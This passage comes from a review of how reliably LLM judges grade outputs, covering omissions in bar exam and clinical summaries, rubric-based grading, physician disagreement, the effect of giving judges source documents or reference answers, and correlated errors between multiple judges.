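Adding examples changed the second kind of error. With the three-point scale, the share of misses in which the judge hadn't identified the omission fell from 77.0% to 49.9%, while the share in which it identified the omission but rated it unimportant rose by 27.3 points. There were fewer misses overall, so some of the newly identified omissions led to a correct verdict, but prompting the judge to look harder evidently didn't enable it to tell which omissions matter.

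### Noticing a gap and weighing it

A mock Thai bar examination shows how far graders can differ about an omission they were all told to expect. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave 15 essays to three trained examiners and 26 models. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules and an official answer.

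In one question, a company replaces its directors and registers the change, but the change has not yet appeared in the Royal Gazette. Two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. Can the seller make the company pay? The official answer is yes, because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code prevents a company from using its directors' lack of authority as a defence against an outsider who acted in good faith.

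One essay, labelled Item C1, reaches the right conclusion and argues that outsiders couldn't be presumed to know about the change, but it never cites Section 1023/1.

| Grader | Score out of 10 | View of the missing section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examiner A | 1 | Decisive, so minimal credit |
| Examiner B | 7 | Implied but not named |
| Examiner C | 8 | Reasoning acceptable without it |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | Missing, reasoning "acceptable" |
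| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | Not named, but the good-faith argument is there |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | Missing, reasoning otherwise sound |

All three models detected the omission, and so did examiners A and B, but the two examiners' scores were six points apart. The grading rules allow 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with "unusable" reasoning, 5 to 6 if the reasoning is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good". They don't specify which category applies when a decisive section is missing, so both the strict and the lenient scores are defensible.

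This was easy to notice because the official answer names the section. The study doesn't measure whether the models would have missed it without that answer. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the official answer, agreement among these three models (Krippendorff's alpha) fell from 0.77 to 0.47 across the 15 essays. This suggests that the models applied more varied standards for what a good essay should contain when they had no reference answer.

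Even when graders had the official answer, their comments weren't always accurate. In the published translation, Item C1 cites only Section 66 by number, yet examiner A and all three models describe the essay as relying on Section 1023. Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro both gave 7 to a second essay with the same omission. Claude credited the candidate with using Section 1023/1, while GPT-5.4 Pro commented that the essay didn't make that section explicit, a difference the scores don't show.

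Three of the 15 essays had this omission, and they account for most of the disagreement among the examiners. The examiners' alpha was 0.36 on all 15 essays and 0.73 without these three essays. Most models graded the three essays leniently. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 out of 10 on them, and only GPT-5.4 Nano averaged below 3. No model consistently graded like examiner A.

A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the average examiner will therefore tend to get scores that reflect the majority view and leave out the minority view. High agreement among models is also weak evidence that they are right, since they may all interpret an ambiguous rule the same way. But the study had only three examiners, too few to show how common the strict view is in the profession.

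### Learning what matters from past summaries

Hospitals already have years of summaries that show what doctors consider important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) use these summaries to train a detector that finds omissions in the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts a patient's stay.

The researchers collected 5,000 admissions containing 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5 mini compared each sentence with the clinician's summary and labelled it as directly included, indirectly related or not related. The researchers then trained a fairly small model to predict from the notes alone whether a sentence would be reflected in the summary. Labelling all 5,000 admissions cost only about $678 because clinicians had already written the summaries, which was the expensive part.

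To check a new summary, the system ranks the sentences in the patient's notes by that prediction and keeps the top K, here 100. An LLM then decides whether the summary covers each of them. The candidate omissions are

O(B) = Top_K(S) ∩ {s ∈ S : c(s, B) = 0}

where S is the set of sentences in the notes, B is the summary, and c(s, B) is 0 when the summary doesn't cover sentence s. On average, about 25 of the 100 sentences were uncovered. The trained model does the weighing, and the LLM only answers closed checks.

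For the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 admissions. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR for each summary, and ten from a pipeline in which GPT-5 mini judged the importance of every sentence. Both pipelines used the same model to check coverage, so the test compared their ways of deciding what matters. The clinicians didn't know which pipeline had produced which candidates.

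| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Full LLM pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR did better on both measures, by a wider margin on the stricter one. It had no clear advantage when the clinicians considered only the top candidate for each summary. It was also 5.6 to 6.7 times cheaper to run, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

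These numbers measure precision among ten candidates, not recall. Finding every omission would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission, which wasn't feasible for Lin and colleagues. The top 100 sentences included only about 52% of those labelled as reflected in clinicians' summaries, and the system can't flag anything outside them. Notes are repetitive, though, so a fact in an excluded sentence may also appear in one of the top 100. The system removes only exact duplicates, so some of the 5.64 confirmed sentences may describe the same missing fact.

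Reviewers saw a short model-written explanation of each candidate omission, which may have influenced them, and the test included no decoys to show how readily they would confirm a false omission. These weaknesses applied to both pipelines, so they affect the totals more than the difference between the pipelines.

Most of the errors were in judging importance. At least one clinician rejected 179 of OmitEHR's 250 candidate omissions, 146 as unimportant and 66 as already covered by the summary (some for both reasons).

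Past summaries are also an imperfect guide to what a new one should include. If doctors at a hospital routinely leave out a useful fact, the model learns that it doesn't matter. The discrepancies in clinicians' own consultation notes suggest this is a real concern. Still, learning from thousands of doctors' decisions seems a better way to judge importance than giving a model a general instruction, at least for documents that doctors have written many times.

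### Rubrics written by experts

For questions with no such history, experts can write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for what a complete answer should contain, which serves the same purpose as a list of key facts for a summary. *RubricsTree* (2026) evaluates personal health assistants with a tree of such criteria. Its agreement with a panel of six experts reached a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for a method based on general principles. This shows that the judge applied the criteria much as experts would, but it does not show that the criteria were complete.

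The main requirement is physicians' time. HealthBench involved 262 physicians, and just checking how well a grader applied its criteria took 60,896 judgements. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two groups of physicians, one with 45 members, on 82,500 rubric decisions. A developer can reuse a rubric for every new model that answers the same question, but a chatbot's users keep asking new questions.

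*GAPS* (2025) raises the further objection that experts choose and weight criteria without giving a transparent reason for their priorities. It instead generates rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion traceable and costs less. But a guideline may not mention something as specific as a weight falling on a pregnant woman's abdomen.

As with a reference answer, the judge doesn't mark anything the rubric leaves out. A rubric can also let false statements through. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts errors into medical answers and grades the original and altered versions separately. When an error doesn't change the verdict on any criterion, the two versions get the same score. Adding criteria reduces these gaps but increases the risk of penalising a sensible short answer for leaving out something minor.

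### How far human disagreement limits a judge

Physicians often disagree even when they have a rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all the verdicts were "met", two people answering at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4.

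Disagreement between physicians limits how closely any judge can match them. If two physicians review each case and agree in 77.5% of cases, a judge can match both in those cases but only one in the rest, so it can match at most about 89% of their individual verdicts. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, which leaves it little room to improve on this measure.

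The ceiling applies to closed checks, and it is probably lower when someone has to decide what belongs. The two clinicians in the OmitEHR review saw the same candidate omissions and the same notes, but of the 141 candidates that at least one confirmed, both confirmed only 71.

This kind of disagreement between clinicians could explain part of the near-chance results on MedExpert. If another clinician would have labelled many of the answers differently, even an excellent judge would have had a mediocre AUC. But disagreement can't easily explain all of the results, because in many of their misses the judges showed no sign of having detected the omission.

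Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of it to the particular case, since the criterion the physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving graders missing details, such as the patient's age or other medicines, might help, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice for the analysis, so some of the remaining disagreement may be inconsistency that would appear even if one physician graded a case twice.

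## Plausible but wrong content

To find an omission, a judge has to work out what ought to be there. A false statement is in the text for the judge to read, but if it is fluent, the judge can tell it from a true one only when the contradicting fact is in the prompt or the model already knows it. In clinical notes, for example, judges catch most false statements when they have the transcript.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An LLM judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. With the passages in the prompt, the same judge found the price range and flagged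 the reply.

### What the judge can see

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied what the judge saw in a series of experiments. A "blind" judge gets the output, sometimes with the question. An "informed" judge also gets the material the output was supposed to respect, such as the retrieved passages or a news article.

In one experiment, three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had already compared with a source document. The blind judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587, and the informed judges had 0.775 to 0.795. Guessing would give 0.5. The least accurate informed judge did far better than the most accurate blind one, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

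A better model can't fully solve this problem. Let y be the assistant's reply and w the passages it retrieved, and let a(y, w) record whether the reply is acceptable. If the passages don't mention cost, the reply is right. If other passages, w′, give a price range, the same reply is wrong. So a(y, w) ≠ a(y, w′), but a judge that receives only y has the same input in both cases, and any verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them. General knowledge can make the judge more likely to be right, since articles about house extensions usually mention prices, but it can't show what these three passages contained.

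A blind judge can err by flagging too much. On sentences from news summaries, one such judge flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones, so its high detection rate is weak evidence that it can tell false sentences from correct ones.

Looking for contradictions within the answer didn't help either. When Kumar and colleagues added a tool that did this, the share of errors the blind judge found fell from 65% to 30%. The errors contradicted the source, not other parts of the answer.

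Giving a judge the wrong document can make it look better if only the errors it finds are counted. With a document from a different question, a judge found 76% of the errors, up from 61% with no document, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per faultless answer. With the right document, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per faultless answer.

False alarms are harmful when a system revises its work in response to them. In a test of instruction following, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% after one round of feedback from a blind judge. Telling the model to revise, with no feedback, raised the share to 87%. The blind judge hadn't seen the instructions, which would be unusual in practice. But in a similar test with questions, the judge saw the question and lacked only the source, and the revised answers were still worse than the originals.

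The judge can find false statements without seeing the whole source. Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, and raised slightly more false alarms. This shortcut wouldn't work for omissions, because it selects source sentences by matching them to claims in the output, and an omitted fact isn't in the output to be matched.

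Some of these results depend on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the errors that people had marked. On one set of 562 errors, the judge counted as finding 65% when blind and 91% when informed under a lenient method. Under a strict method that only compared quoted text, the figures were 95% and 92%, because blind judges quote so much of the answer. The balanced accuracies for the 1,100 claims don't depend on this matching. Having the source also isn't always enough. On long summaries, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, perhaps because the judge couldn't make use of such a long text.

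### One right answer or many acceptable ones

Many developers already have reference answers and could show the judge one of those instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries, with 632 sentences that people had labelled true or false, and on 500 pairs of answers to questions, with one correct and one invented answer in each pair. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

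| Shown besides the output | News summaries | Question answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No evidence | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

For the questions, the reference worked better than the source. For the summaries, the reference was no better than no evidence, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit.

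The earlier story about a library closure shows the difference. Suppose the question is how the council voted and the reference answer is "6 to 5". Any other result is wrong, so a judge can check an answer by comparing it with the reference. Now suppose the reference is a summary that mentions the vote and the closing date, and the summary under review also mentions the petition with 4,000 signatures. The sentence about the petition is true because the petition is in the article, but the reference doesn't support it. A judge that uses the reference as its evidence will wrongly mark the sentence as false.

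The false alarms fit this explanation. The judge flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had the article, 85% when it had the reference instead, and 70% when it had both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied mainly on the reference when it had both, because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. They present this as an interpretation and did not measure it.

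A reference summary can still help find omissions. In FineSurE, the judge checks whether the reference's facts appear in the summary under review, so extra true sentences there don't count against it in this check.

The result for question answering comes from an exploratory run, although two repeats gave almost the same scores. Part of the advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes false alarms easy to avoid. The judge flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. Detection of invented answers improved less, from 85.0% with the source to 88.2% with the reference.

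The 0.645 in the first row is also oddly low. In that condition, the judge saw the question and flagged 54% of the correct answers. Without the question, it flagged only 20%, and its balanced accuracy was 0.145 higher, at about 0.79. Compared with that baseline, the source added only about 0.06. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question leads the judge to generate its own answer and grade against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the whole cause.

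An incomplete reference can mislead a judge even on short factual questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges relying only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Without a source or a reference answer, a judge can rely only on its own knowledge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested four judges without an answer key on PopQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. At the default threshold, the judges accepted 18% to 55% of the wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) examined the same weakness in three languages. It measured what each judge knew about the task, then how the presence and position of a reference answer in the prompt affected the judge's verdicts.

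Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on whether it can answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models also served as judges.

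In one version of the task, the judge saw a correct answer and an incorrect one and had to choose between them, so it couldn't approve everything. The next table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, in the first version of the paper.

| Reference shown | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
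| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written by an expert | 0.86 | 0.80 |

(The revised version from April 2026 gives 0.86 and 0.16 for the middle row.) GPT-4o judged nearly as well on questions it couldn't answer as on those it could, as long as it had an expert's answer as the reference. When it used its own answer instead, it judged well only if that answer was right.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that, without a correct reference, judges agree well with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. The top row shows how this can be reconciled with Lin's finding that answering a question correctly only weakly predicts judging it correctly. GPT-4o judged better on questions it could answer, but its agreement with experts was still only 0.51. Agreement rose to 0.78 when the prompt included its own correct answer, so the model evidently hadn't been making full use of its ability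 to answer them. Some of the difference between the columns may also come from difficulty, since wrong answers to hard questions are probably harder to spot.

A small model with a good reference can judge better than a stronger model without one. Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.56 when given expert references, while GPT-4o had 0.47 without any. But a wrong reference can be worse than none. In a separate test, judges marked single answers to questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.21 when the judges were given references that people had deliberately made wrong, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference.

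Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. But an expert doesn't have to write every reference, because those that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked nearly as well as expert ones, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Verifying a model's answer saves some of the roughly one hour that each question and answer took to prepare, but it still requires a person who can tell whether the answer is right.

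A judge may find an error and still not mark it down enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares how language-model judges and experts grade students' mathematics. The experts required certain steps, while the judges tended to grade leniently when a solution followed a plausible path or ended with the right answer. In two of the cases the paper describes, the judge identified the student's main error and still gave too high a score. The medical judges that detected an omission but rated it unimportant had a similar problem.

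### A reference the judge does not believe

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do by replacing reference answers with false ones. The judge's task is to mark answers against whichever reference it gets. For example, the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper might change from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. The judge should then accept an answer that names Joyce John II and reject one that names Buffon.

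Thirteen models judged answers to four sets of questions. Most were almost perfectly accurate with the original references and much less accurate with the replacements. The next table gives accuracy in percent on SciQ, a set of science questions, where it fell especially far. "Random" replacements are unrelated answers of the same general type, and "plausible" ones are believable mistakes.

| Judge | Original → random | Original → plausible |
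| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

Llama's 36.2% is worse than the 50% a judge would score by rejecting every answer, because half the answers match the replacement. To score that low, Llama must have accepted at least 27.6% of the answers that contradict the reference, presumably because it treated them as true.

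Lee and colleagues tested this explanation on questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference. When they replaced the reference with one that matched the judge's answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could evidently follow the instructions, and failed mainly when the reference conflicted with their own answers.

A judge is sometimes right to overrule a false reference. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, some judges detected that a reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly anyway. In Lee's experiment, this counts as a failure because the judge's task is to follow the reference. Overruling the reference does harm when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for instance after a sports record has changed. Such a reference would be plausible, so the right-hand column probably reflects the practical risk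 better than the random replacements do.

Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges and report that more detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step didn't solve it. In their results, though, some models seem to have largely overcome it. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost far less than the ordinary version.

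### A record with gaps

Judges can also trust the material they receive too much. An answer may quote a rule or technical standard accurately and still be wrong because a newer document has replaced it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice this, using 48 internet standards that later ones had replaced.

Each answer said which standard covered a topic on a given date. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. Shah and colleagues removed any sentence in the abstracts that said one standard had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer it. In some conditions, the judge also got a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the cited standard had been replaced, since a complaint about something else wouldn't show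 that it had found the error.

With a correct record, the judges caught nearly all the outdated citations. A program that only looked up each standard in the record would have caught them all. Shah and colleagues then deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from the record, so it listed those old standards as still in force. The next table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
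| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The lookup would catch none of these errors, so every judge except Gemma added something to the record. But every judge would have done better without the record. The prompt still contained the information needed to catch the errors, yet the judges mostly passed the answers without comment.

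Believing the record is partly reasonable. With the explicit statements removed, the texts gave only indirect evidence of replacement, such as similar titles and abstracts, and a careful person might also trust an official record over that. But the drop also occurred when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true and allowed for a gap in the record.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or describing it as an unverified note, restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about standards that newer ones had updated but not replaced. Shah and colleagues add a case study of Indian rooftop-solar regulations, but its answer key failed their own quality checks, so the evidence about legal text is much weaker.

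These judges accepted a faulty record, while many of Lee's judges rejected a false reference. The models' prior knowledge may explain the difference. A model can hold a firm belief about a well-known scientific fact, but it is less likely to have information on whether a particular internet standard is still in force.

### Asking a second model

Developers often add a second judge to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of false answers and a majority vote decides. The vote misses about 10% if their mistakes are independent, but still misses 20% if they all miss the same answers.

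In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often three LLM judges made the same mistakes as Jev, a model that works like a classifier. On seven sets of human-rated material, including essays and dialogues, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answers as Jev more often than independent errors would explain, even though Jev writes no text and only gives a probability for each permitted answer. The excess was 8.6 percentage points on the essays and between 18.8 and 34.2 on the other six sets.

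The overlap was greater for the mistakes Jev was most confident about. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors from each set, and the LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8%. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to a second judge would never have these errors checked, and a second judge would rarely have corrected them anyway. Perplexity's Decider, another model of this type, overlapped less with the LLM judges on HealthBench. They repeated its most confident errors in 44.4% of verdicts, compared with 24.8% expected if errors were independent.

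The combined systems therefore gained little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a cascade, in which Jev gives the first verdict and passes uncertain cases to one of the three LLM judges. The best cascade was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the strongest single judge, even when they chose the cut-off using the test data. Pooling the judges' verdicts gave no clear improvement over using the most accurate judge alone.

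Some of these shared errors may really be disagreements among people. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The judges may also have lacked the unwritten conventions that the raters followed. But disagreement among raters can't explain why the models repeated the same wrong answer on items where all the raters agreed. Rao and Callison-Burch can't tell whether similar training data is responsible. They also cite earlier research on more than 350 models, which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies.

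Another way to combine judges is a minority veto, in which a few rejections outweigh a majority of approvals. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), the paper behind the AICET study of programming feedback, proposes this method. It makes sense when judges accept too many bad answers, as they did in that study, but it will also reject more good ones, and it can't catch a falsehood that every judge accepts.

Judges can also make the same error because they see the same evidence. The three blind judges that Kumar and colleagues tested came from two companies and differed greatly in price, but their balanced accuracies were within 0.022 of one another. If a second blind judge were added, neither judge would have read the passages about the cost of a second floor.
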